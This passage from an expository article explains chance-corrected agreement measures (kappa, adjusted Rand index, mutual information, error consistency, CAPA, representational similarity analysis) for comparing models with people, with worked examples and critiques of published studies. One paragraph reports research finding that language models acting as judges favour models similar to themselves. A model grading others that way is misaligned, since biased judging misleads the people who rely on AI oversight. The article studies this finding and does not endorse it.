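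Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 96% of the deceptive beliefs and 71% of the temporal ones, while Mistral Large identified 32% and 18%. Gemini lost points because it gave special labels to too many neutral beliefs. If all four labels count equally, Gemini averages 73%, Mistral Large 39% and the baseline 25%. The model with the highest raw agreement would therefore have been a poor choice for detecting deception.

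### Comparing groups instead of answers

Some comparisons don't involve a fixed list of answers. People may sort items into groups, while a clustering algorithm sorts the model's representations of the same items. The algorithm's groups have no names, so it isn't obvious which one should match the human group of animals. The Rand index avoids this problem because it is the share of item pairs that are either together in both groupings or separate in both.

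Suppose people sort six items into {dog, cat, horse} and {car, bus, bike}. The model's groups are {dog, cat}, {horse, car, bus} and {bike}. Six items form 15 pairs. Both groupings put dog with cat and car with bus, and both separate another seven pairs, such as dog and car. They therefore agree on 9 of the 15 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 9/15 = 0.60.

Most of these matches are pairs that both groupings separate, which can easily happen by chance. A grouping that puts every item in its own group contains no information about people's categories, but it also scores 0.60 because it matches people on all nine pairs that they separate.

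The adjusted Rand index corrects for this in the same way as kappa, with "together" and "apart" as the two answers. People put 6 of the 15 pairs together, a rate of 0.40, and the model puts 4 together, a rate of 0.267. The expected Rand index is

0.40 × 0.267 + 0.60 × 0.733 = 0.547,

and the adjusted index is (0.60 − 0.547) / (1 − 0.547) = 0.12. The grouping with every item on its own gets 0.

The correction becomes more important as the number of groups rises, because two random groupings will then both separate most pairs of items, and so agree on them by chance. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) gives a formula for this chance agreement. If two random groupings each divide several hundred items into ten groups, they will agree on about 82% of the pairs.

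### Adjusted mutual information

Another common score uses information theory. The entropy of a grouping measures how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the items, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

measured in bits. The two human groups of three have an entropy of 1 bit, and the model's groups of two, three and one have 1.46 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that one grouping reveals about the other. It equals the sum of the two entropies minus the entropy of the combined grouping, in which items share a group only if both people and the model put them together. In this example it is 1 + 1.46 − 1.92 = 0.54 bits, so learning an item's model group removes about half of the uncertainty about its human group.

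Dividing the mutual information by the average of the two entropies, 1.23 bits, gives a normalized mutual information of 0.44. Like the Rand index, this score is biased toward groupings with many groups. Putting every item in its own group would raise the score to 0.56, because an item's identity trivially determines its human category.

Adjusted mutual information subtracts the mutual information expected by chance. Shuffling the items among groups of the same sizes gives an average of 0.39 bits, so the adjusted score is (0.54 − 0.39) / (1.23 − 0.39) = 0.18. A grouping that puts every item in its own group scores 0, because shuffling doesn't change its mutual information.

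This score also depends on the choice of maximum, for which Gates and Ahn list at least six proposals in the literature. Using the smaller of the two entropies instead of their average would raise the model's score to 0.25, and using the larger would lower it to 0.14. A published value is hard to compare with others unless the researchers say which maximum they used.

### What counts as a random grouping

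Gates and Ahn compare shuffling items among groups of fixed sizes with two other ways to produce a random grouping. One draws at random from all groupings with the same number of groups, whatever their sizes, and the other draws from all possible groupings. There are 60 ways to divide six items into groups of three, two and one, 90 ways to divide them into any three groups, and 203 ways to divide them into any number of groups.

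Gates and Ahn also distinguish between treating both groupings as random and holding one of them fixed. They consider the second more reasonable when one grouping is a reference, as human categories are here. The adjusted Rand index for the six items comes out as follows:

| Source of random groupings | Both groupings random | Human grouping fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same group sizes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
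| Same number of groups | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| All possible groupings | −0.05 | 0.11 |

When the chance baseline treats both groupings as random, the same sorting by the model can score above or below chance. The score in the last row is negative because people and the model agree on 60% of pairs, slightly less than the 62% that two random groupings of six items agree on, on average. Random groupings agree this often because they tend to have several small groups, so both separate most pairs.

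Fixing the human categories makes the differences almost disappear because all three sources put a random pair of items together at a similar rate, between 26% and 28%. This won't happen in every dataset. Gates and Ahn show that the choice of what to hold fixed can change which groupings count as most similar, and they found that almost no study justifies its choice.

They object mainly to using the usual adjusted scores with k-means, probably the most common clustering algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of groups, but k-means determines their sizes, which can vary widely between runs. The adjusted scores hold those sizes fixed, so they don't represent what k-means could have produced by chance.

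### Category match in language models

Shani and colleagues used k-means and adjusted mutual information, so their main score of about 0.55 is already corrected for chance. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The three human studies ranged from 48 items in 8 categories to 552 items in 10.

The mismatch between k-means and the usual correction probably matters little for the largest study. A standard approximation gives the mutual information expected between two unrelated groupings as

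(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of groups and N is the number of items. For 552 items in 10 groups, this is about 0.1 bits out of a possible 3.3, so a different random model could hardly change the result. For 48 items in 8 groups, it is about 0.7 bits out of 3. There, chance accounts for a quarter of the scale, and the way researchers define it could matter.

Shani and colleagues computed the score at several layers of each model and reported the highest as the main result. This inflates the main scores slightly, because the correction assumes a single comparison. The input representations, which don't yet reflect the surrounding words, averaged about 0.45. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

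The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its score started near zero and reached about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. This suggests that the agreement comes from what the model learned, not from the clustering procedure.

A table in the paper's appendix conflicts with these results. It gives input-level scores for individual models, and none exceeds 0.29, although the main text reports an average of about 0.45. BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 across the three studies, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04 on all of them. The table also contains negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least some of its numbers or labels must be wrong. Only the main text supports the figure of 0.55, and the exact value is less certain than the paper's wording suggests.

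For their typicality test, Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of an item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category name, "bird". They then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings. Rank correlation averages 0 when two rankings are unrelated, so it needs no further correction for chance.

The correlations at the input were about 0.15 for Llama 3 70B and between 0.25 and 0.38 for BERT-large. The much simpler Word2Vec had correlations between 0.35 and 0.44, and the highest on the two larger studies. Larger and newer models were therefore no better at capturing typicality on this measure.

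Agreement with human categories and agreement with human typicality judgments also tended to peak at different layers. At the layer where BERT-large best matched human categories, such as birds and furniture, its correlations with how typical people consider each category member fell to between −0.12 and 0.15.

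## Do models and people err on the same items?

Researchers can apply kappa to mistakes as well as answers. They mark each answer right or wrong, then check how often the model and the person are wrong on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues proposed this measure, called error consistency, because the few mistakes accurate observers make are more informative about how they work than the many answers they all get right.

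### From right and wrong answers to a score

Suppose a person and a model each sort 400 pictures into 16 categories, with these invented results:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 264 | 56 | 320 |
| Model wrong | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The two are both right or both wrong on 308 of the 400 pictures, an observed overlap of 0.77. With accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80, the overlap expected by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.34. Both are wrong on 44 pictures, compared with the 20 expected if their mistakes were independent.

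The two accuracies also limit how high or low kappa can go. The overlap can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, because the more accurate observer must be right on some pictures that the other gets wrong. It also can't fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. In the example, these limits are 0.95 and 0.55, so kappa must lie between −0.29 and 0.86.

The upper limit on kappa drops quickly as the difference between the two accuracies grows. If the model were right on 95% of the pictures, its kappa with this person could be at most 0.27, even if the person also missed every picture that the model missed. A perfect model would have a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

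High error consistency is necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, because some pictures would be hard under almost any strategy. If a silhouette hides the parts that distinguish a dog from a bear, an observer who relies on overall shape and one who relies on small details of the outline may both misidentify it. Because the two observers' accuracies limit kappa, a low score is evidence against a shared strategy only if those accuracies allowed a high one.

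### The first comparison of networks with people

Geirhos and colleagues used data from earlier experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Ten people judged three sets of altered images:

- 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another
- 160 line drawings
- 160 black silhouettes

Two people judged a set of ordinary photographs. The researchers gave the same photographs to 16 convolutional networks, the standard type of vision model at the time. All 16 had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

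On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Agreement between people and ResNet-50 was also close to zero on the line drawings. The networks agreed with each other more than people did on all three altered sets. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between two networks with different designs.

The study also tested CORnet-S, which was modelled on the brain's visual system and predicted the activity of brain cells very well. Its kappa with people on the cue-conflict images was 0.07, no better than ResNet-50's, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

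The accuracies in the paper's appendix weaken this conclusion. On cue-conflict images, the researchers counted the shape category as the right answer. People were right on 62% to 86% of the images and the 16 networks on 12% to 27%. This gap limited kappa to about 0.12 for ResNet-50 and a person of average accuracy, so the observed 0.07 was more than half of the maximum. For the line drawings, the maximum for an average network and an average person was about 0.08, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed.

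The accuracy gap is a real difference between networks and people, since the networks mostly failed to classify images by shape. But accuracy alone already shows this, and error consistency was meant to add information beyond accuracy. The silhouettes were a better test because the networks averaged about 45% accuracy and people 75%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.42. Networks agreed more with people on these images, and the agreement rose with the networks' ImageNet accuracy.

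Networks trained to rely more on shape made more human-like errors on the cue-conflict images. As the share of their decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 81%, their kappa with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Part of this increase may again come from accuracy, because relying on shape also helped these networks get more answers right.

The ordinary photographs are the best evidence for the original conclusion. People and networks were each right about 96% of the time, so an accuracy gap can't explain why their errors differed. However, this test had only two human observers and very few errors to compare.

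### The objection from decision variables

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, object to error consistency on two grounds. One is the accuracy gap. They show that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa can't exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²),

whatever the accuracies are. The limit is 0.80 for a gap of 10 percentage points, 0.45 for 30 points and 0.12 for 60 points. In the line-drawing data, they found low kappas between people and networks, whose accuracies were far apart, and high kappas among networks, whose accuracies were similar.

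Their other objection is to how researchers convert a network's output into an answer. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 narrow classes, such as individual dog breeds, but the experiment needed a choice among 16 broad ones. Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the narrow classes within each broad class and chose the broad class with the highest average. Qian and colleagues found that this rule made the networks choose some broad classes far too often. Networks that overuse the same classes will be wrong on the same images, which raises their kappa with each other.

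To test this, Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging rule with a simple classifier trained on each network's activations for the line drawings and tested on held-out drawings. The networks became more accurate and less biased toward particular categories, and their kappas with each other fell substantially. The close agreement between networks therefore came partly from the averaging rule used to read out their answers.

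One argument for the original averaging rule, though, is that it stays closer to what the network outputs, while a trained classifier shows what someone could decode from the network's activations. If a network overuses "bird", someone trying to predict its behaviour would want the score to reflect that.

Qian and colleagues propose comparing the evidence behind each decision instead of the decision itself. For a task such as telling cars from chairs, they look for the direction in a network's activations that best separates the two classes and record each image's position along it. This position, called the decision variable, is high for an obvious car, low for an obvious chair and in between for doubtful images. They do the same for the second observer, then correlate the two sets of positions across the images of each class. A high correlation among the cars means that both observers find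 the same cars more car-like. A general preference for answering "car" shifts all of an observer's positions equally, so it doesn't change the correlation.

Noise in the measurements lowers such a correlation, so the researchers correct for it. They split each observer's neurons or network units into two halves and compute the decision variable separately from each half. The corrected score is

r(between observers) / r(within observers),

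where the top is the average correlation between halves from different observers and the bottom is the average correlation between halves from the same observer. If the halves correlate at 0.3 between observers and 0.6 within them, the corrected score is 0.5.

The method needs internal activity, so Qian and colleagues used recordings from two monkeys instead of human answers. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in two visual areas of the brain and 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57. The decision variables of 43 ImageNet networks correlated with the monkeys' at 0.29 on average, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had lower correlations.

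They also computed kappa from the same recordings, using trained classifiers to turn both brain activity and network activations into answers. Kappa was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. Networks no longer agreed with each other much more than the monkeys did, but agreement between networks and monkeys was still lower than agreement between the monkeys. The objection undermines the claim that networks are unusually alike and makes the size of the human–machine gap in the 2020 data uncertain, but a gap between networks and brains remains.

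Decision variable correlation has its own baseline problem. The raw pixels of the images, with no network, correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20, so a network's 0.29 is less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero. Researchers also can't use the method on commercial models whose activations are private, whereas they can compute error consistency from the answers alone.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

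Klein and colleagues interpret a kappa of 0.34 by imagining a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items. On the rest, its results are independent of the person's. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied, so 0.34 corresponds to copying 34% of the items.

When the accuracies differ, kappa is the share copied multiplied by a mismatch factor:

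κ = c × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)],

where c is the share copied, p₁ the person's accuracy and p₂ the model's accuracy over all items. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time and the model copies 40% of the person's results. Kappa then depends on how the model does on the other 60%:

| Model's results on the items it doesn't copy | Model's overall accuracy | Mismatch factor | Kappa |
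|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Always right | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Always wrong | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

All three models copy the person equally often, but their kappas range from 0.25 to 0.50. If the person were right on exactly half the items, the factor would be 1 and kappa would be 0.40 in every row. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items so that people get about half of them right, which makes the scores of models with different accuracies comparable.

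### How many items a comparison needs

Error consistency is also noisy, because it depends heavily on a small number of shared mistakes. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap earlier work had reported between people and machines. Scores also come out too low when an observer is nearly always right, because some of the random resamples behind the interval then contain no errors by that observer and give a kappa of zero.

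This is why many differences between models disappeared in a re-analysis of two benchmarks. One of them, model-vs-human (2021), compares 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered or unusual images, usually with four to six people per kind. The gap between humans and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

The models' overall order was fairly stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with 10,000 resampled rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. A model near the top of the list is probably more consistent with people than one near the bottom, but a difference of a few places means little. On the other benchmark, Brain-Score, which ranks models by their similarity to the brain, any of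 the top ten could have been second on error consistency.

The researchers advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. This conflicts somewhat with their advice that people should be right on half of the items, because the table above shows that the mismatch factor still matters at 75%. It is reasonable to aim for an accuracy between 50% and 75% and to report each observer's accuracy along with kappa.

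### Recent models on silhouettes

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 more recent models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study and compared the results with the ten people's original answers. Those people were right 71.9% of the time on these images. Their average kappa with each other, which serves as the human ceiling, was 0.489.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of these reached the ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The other 30 had a median kappa of 78% of the ceiling. Across all 45 models, accuracy and kappa had a rank correlation of only 0.38. Some examples show how far the two can diverge:

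| | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.700 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |

SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP, was right on 67 of the 80 silhouettes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 62. Claude made more mistakes, but more of them were on silhouettes that people also found hard.

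Athreya and Malladi explain the difference with a short piece of algebra. For each image i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of the ten people who are right. The observed overlap is the average of mᵢpᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the expected overlap leaves twice the covariance of m and p, so

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected overlap).

The covariance is high if the model tends to be right where most people are right and wrong where most people are wrong. Kappa therefore measures whether the same images are difficult for the model and for people. The match, expressed as a correlation, was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

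The researchers infer that accuracy does not constrain kappa, which is a little too strong. For a person of average accuracy, the highest possible kappa is 0.66 with SigLIP and 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.6, because SigLIP's accuracy is further from the human level. SigLIP reached 55% of its maximum and Claude 69%. The accuracy gap explains some of the difference in kappa between the two models, but apparently not all of it.

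Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the average of the other nine, and the scores ran from 0.313 to 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.589 is above the ceiling but within this range, so it doesn't show that Claude is more human than people. Kappas between individual people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi describe Claude's result as parity with people.

Even parity is uncertain with so few images. If Claude Opus 4.6 had missed one silhouette that nine out of ten people recognised, instead of one that only two recognised, its kappa would have dropped by about 0.05. GPT-5.4-Pro scored 0.493, which is 0.004 above the ceiling, but the researchers left out six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. The highest of 45 noisy scores is also likely to be too high, because luck helps a model reach the top.

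The scores of closely related models also call for caution. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.329 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.389, both far below their predecessor's. Later training may have made the models' errors less human-like, but noise could also account for much of the drop. If an interval is 0.2 wide at 400 trials, it should be about 0.45 wide at 80. Averaging over ten people reduces the noise somewhat, but the test still falls far short of the 1,000 trials Klein and colleagues recommend. The results are good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like errors, but weak evidence about which model's errors are most human-like.

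### Matching what people and models see

People in these experiments usually see an image for a fifth of a second, while a model receives every pixel. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether this difference in input lowers the scores. They blurred the images in the model-vs-human benchmark before giving them to a large CLIP-type model, which they left unchanged. The model's kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people.

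When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, the CLIP-type model's kappa rose to 0.35 without any generative training. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. They had suggested that learning to generate images made its vision more human-like. The new result counts against that explanation, because Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

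Because the researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the best score on the same benchmark, they also tried a filter that wasn't fitted to it. This filter was based on measurements from 1979 of how well people see fine detail at short viewing times, and the model still scored 0.365 with it.

The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Some of the gain may therefore come from closing the accuracy gap rather than from giving the model the same visual information as people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible kappa on the benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible kappa approaches zero.

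In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, such as covering an image with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, but kappas between models and people ranged only from 0 to about 0.4. The researchers concluded that models had become better without becoming more human-like. That may be right, but on distortions where models far outperform people, kappa would be low even if people also missed every image the models missed.

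Comparing models only on images of similar difficulty reduces the problem. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) re-sorted the model-vs-human images by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy, so a contrast setting and a noise setting that are equally hard for people go into the same group (*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*). In the hardest group, people were at chance level and their error consistency with each other also collapsed, so a model's low score there is uninformative.

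On items of moderate and high difficulty, people generally agreed with each other more than with any model. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. The ranking of the other two types, convolutional networks and vision transformers, reversed between moderate and high difficulty, which an average over all difficulties would have hidden. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which type did better at which level.

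### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency treats all mistakes alike. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and the model calls it an oven, the two count as agreeing, because both are wrong. This discards useful evidence about whether they share concepts, because confusing a cat with a dog suggests a very different way of grouping objects from confusing it with an oven.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure designed to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. It has the same form as kappa, but counts two observers as agreeing only if they choose the same option.

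The expected agreement has to change too. Goel and colleagues assume that unrelated observers keep their accuracies and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. With k options per question, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

Suppose two observers are each right on 60% of a set of four-option questions. They are both right on 45% and both wrong on 25%. Their error consistency is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.38, whichever wrong answers they choose. For CAPA, the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413, and the score depends on those wrong answers:

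| When both are wrong, they choose | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| The same wrong option a third of the time | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Different wrong options every time | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

With only two options there is just one wrong answer, so the two measures are identical when each observer gives a single answer.

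CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. For each question, the observed agreement is the sum over the options of one model's probability multiplied by the other's. This is the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement uses each model's average probability on the right option in place of its accuracy. Two models that assign 51% and 49% to the same option no longer count as completely different just because they fall on opposite sides of 50%. However, two identical models don't get a perfect score if they split their probability between options. If both assign 60% to one option and 40% to the other, their observed agreement on that question is only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

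The assumption about wrong answers is also questionable. Test writers often include one tempting wrong option, and two observers may both choose it without having much else in common. CAPA counts this as agreement beyond chance. In a comparison with people, the researcher may want this, because being tempted by the same option is a human-like error. But the shared choice could also reflect a superficial clue in the wording that both noticed.

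Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Researchers who use one model in place of human raters may therefore mistake similarity to that model for similarity to people.

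The study didn't compare models with people, but Xu and colleagues did, using a related measure called misclassification agreement. This is how often two observers choose the same wrong category for images they both get wrong. On moderately difficult images, several models came close to the level of agreement between people, although their error consistency was still lower than people's. These models often failed on different images from people, but when both failed on the same image, they tended to mistake it for the same thing.

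## Comparing similarity structures between models and people

Kappa, error consistency and CAPA all compare a model with people one answer at a time. Many researchers think this misses much of what a concept is. In their view, knowing what a wolf is largely means knowing that it is very like a dog, somewhat like a bear and nothing like a truck. A model could name every picture correctly and still get these relations wrong, so these researchers compare the model's similarities across the whole set of items with people's.

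Comparing relations also avoids the need to match individual parts of a model to parts of a person. A model's representation might be a list of 768 numbers, and nothing in a person obviously corresponds to the 300th. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced this problem in neuroscience when relating brain activity, behaviour and computer models. They proposed describing each system by a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different every pair of items is for that system. The tables have the same items as their rows and columns, so researchers can compare them without deciding which neuron corresponds to which part of a model. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, points out that even two members of the same species probably have no exact neuron-to-neuron match.

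### How representational similarity analysis works

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a table of how different people find each pair of items. Researchers can ask people to rate these differences or infer them from odd-one-out choices, reaction times or how often people confuse the items. For the model, they fill a matching table with the distances between its representations of the items. Then they list the entries above the diagonal of each table in the same order and correlate the two lists.

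Four items form six pairs. In this invented example, the distances are ranks from the most similar pair (1) to the least similar (6):

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 |
| car–truck | 2 | 1 |
| wolf–truck | 3 | 4 |
| wolf–car | 4 | 3 |
| dog–car | 5 | 5 |
| dog–truck | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation for m pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1)).

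Four of the ranks differ by 1, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

The calculation must exclude the diagonal of each table. The diagonal compares every item with itself, so it usually contains only zeros, which match in any two tables. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* uses a simulation to show that including the diagonal can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data. With four items, including it would give two unrelated tables an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 instead of 0.

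### Choosing a distance and a correlation

The result depends on how researchers measure distance. Suppose a model represents three items as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0). Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so by this measure the first two items are identical. Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points, is 1.41 from the first item to the second and 1 from the first to the third, so the third item is closer to the first. Another common choice is 1 minus the correlation between two representations, which is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. None of these measures is correct for every purpose, and a researcher who tries several and reports the best result will overstate the agreement.

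Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between the two sets of distances, but people may use a rating scale unevenly. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) therefore recommends rank correlations, which compare only the order of the distances.

Spearman's correlation has its own bias toward crude models that predict many ties. For example, a table that encodes only the two categories has one small distance for dog–wolf and car–truck and one large distance for the other four pairs. Its Spearman correlation with the human distances is 0.83, close to the detailed model's 0.89. Kendall's τₐ counts the comparisons that two lists order the same way, subtracts those they order oppositely, and divides by all comparisons, including ties. It gives the detailed model 11/15 = 0.73 and the two-category table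 only 8/15 = 0.53.

In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, Spearman's correlation ranked two category tables significantly above the model that had generated the data, while τₐ ranked the true model first. But τₐ takes much longer to compute. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* proposes ρₐ, a variant of Spearman's correlation, as an improvement on τₐ.

### Why researchers have to shuffle items

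Like the earlier correlations with typicality ratings, an RSA score needs no kappa-style subtraction, but it is hard to judge how far above 0 a correlation could get by chance. An ordinary significance test treats the six pairs as independent. Of the 720 possible orders of six ranks, 12 correlate with the human order at 0.89 or higher, which gives p = 12/720 = 0.017.

But the pairs aren't independent, because each item appears in several of them. If a model's representation of "dog" is unusual, every distance involving "dog" changes together. The problem grows with the number of items: 67 items form 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs, and each item appears in 66 of them. In a test that treats all 2,211 pairs as independent, a correlation of 0.04 would be significant, even though the study sampled only 67 items.

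To test whether the correlation could have arisen by chance, researchers keep the human table fixed and randomly reassign the item names in the model's table, which moves whole rows and columns together. They recompute the correlation after each shuffle and count how often it is at least as high as the original. Shuffling changes only which items the model's similarities are assigned to, so each shuffled table keeps the model's internal structure.

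Four items can be arranged in 24 ways. Two of these, the correct arrangement and the one that swaps car and truck, give a correlation of 0.89, so the p-value is 2/24 = 0.083. This is about five times the p-value from the test that treats pairs as independent, and it is no longer below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect correlation could not have given a p-value lower than 1/24 = 0.042. Nili and colleagues say that the test needs at least seven items, and their software requires 20.

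Shuffling tests whether a model's similarity structure is unrelated to people's, so it can't show that one model matches people better than another. To test that, Nili and colleagues recommend comparing the models' scores across individual people or using the bootstrap. They also call explaining some part of a brain's similarity structure "a very low bar", since many quite different models can do it.

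### How different systems can get a high score

Beating the shuffled baseline is easy because items differ in many ways at once. In a set of photographs, the animals may be brown, furry and on grass, while the vehicles are shiny and on tarmac. A model that registers only colour will group the animals together, away from the vehicles. People will do the same, but they may be thinking of what the things are. The two similarity tables will correlate well above the baseline, because shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from colour.

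In the four-item example, most of the model's correlation of 0.89 could come from having two groups of two. Eight of the 24 arrangements keep the two animals paired with each other and the two vehicles paired with each other, although some put the animals' names on the vehicles. These eight have an average correlation of 0.69, while the other 16 average −0.34.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case by training two image classifiers. They trained the first on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, and the second on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each. The pixel's position indicated the category. The second classifier was perfect when the pixel was present and close to chance without it, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on the pixel.

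The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary classifier represented as similar, such as cats and dogs. When the test images included the pixels, the RSA score between the two classifiers was about as high as between two ordinary classifiers. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary classifier's distances, although a classifier trained on those images relied just as heavily on the pixel.

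They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' similarity structure as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The RSA scores alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the ordinary network as a model of the monkeys' vision.

Real photographs don't contain planted pixels like these, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that the hierarchies among real categories have a similar effect. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, and probably also in colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these features may produce much the same table as a system that uses another. This makes the problem plausible, but the planted-pixel experiments don't measure how much of a typical RSA score it explains. They show that a high score is compatible with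 completely different features, so researchers have to rule out that possibility in each case.

### Removing what both systems share

One remedy is to describe the suspected confound in a table of its own and calculate a partial correlation, which measures the agreement left after removing what that table predicts. If r is the correlation between the human and model tables, and a and b are their correlations with the confound table, the partial correlation is

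(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

In the four-item example, the confound table contains only the two categories. The human and model tables each correlate with it at 0.83, so the partial correlation between them is (0.886 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686) = 0.64. The human and model tables still agree somewhat, mainly because dog–car and dog–truck are the most distant pairs in both.

Researchers can also keep the raw correlation and change the baseline by shuffling items only within their categories. In this example, they can swap dog with wolf, car with truck, both or neither. The four correlations are 0.43, 0.89, 0.43 and 0.89, which average 0.66. The real score is tied for the highest, so p is 2/4 = 0.5. Four items are far too few for this test, but with 30 animals and 30 vehicles it would show whether the model places individual animals roughly correctly, beyond grouping them as animals.

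Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for how similar the raw inputs are, such as the pixels of two images. If K is a system's similarity table and K₀ the table for the inputs, they use

K − αK₀,

where α is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible. They do this for both systems and compare the remainders.

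The main example uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how well two similarity structures match. Two random networks were made by adding heavy noise to all the parameters of a network trained on photographs. In the first layer, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a copy trained further on other photographs scored only 0.95, although they should have been far more alike. After correction for chance, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

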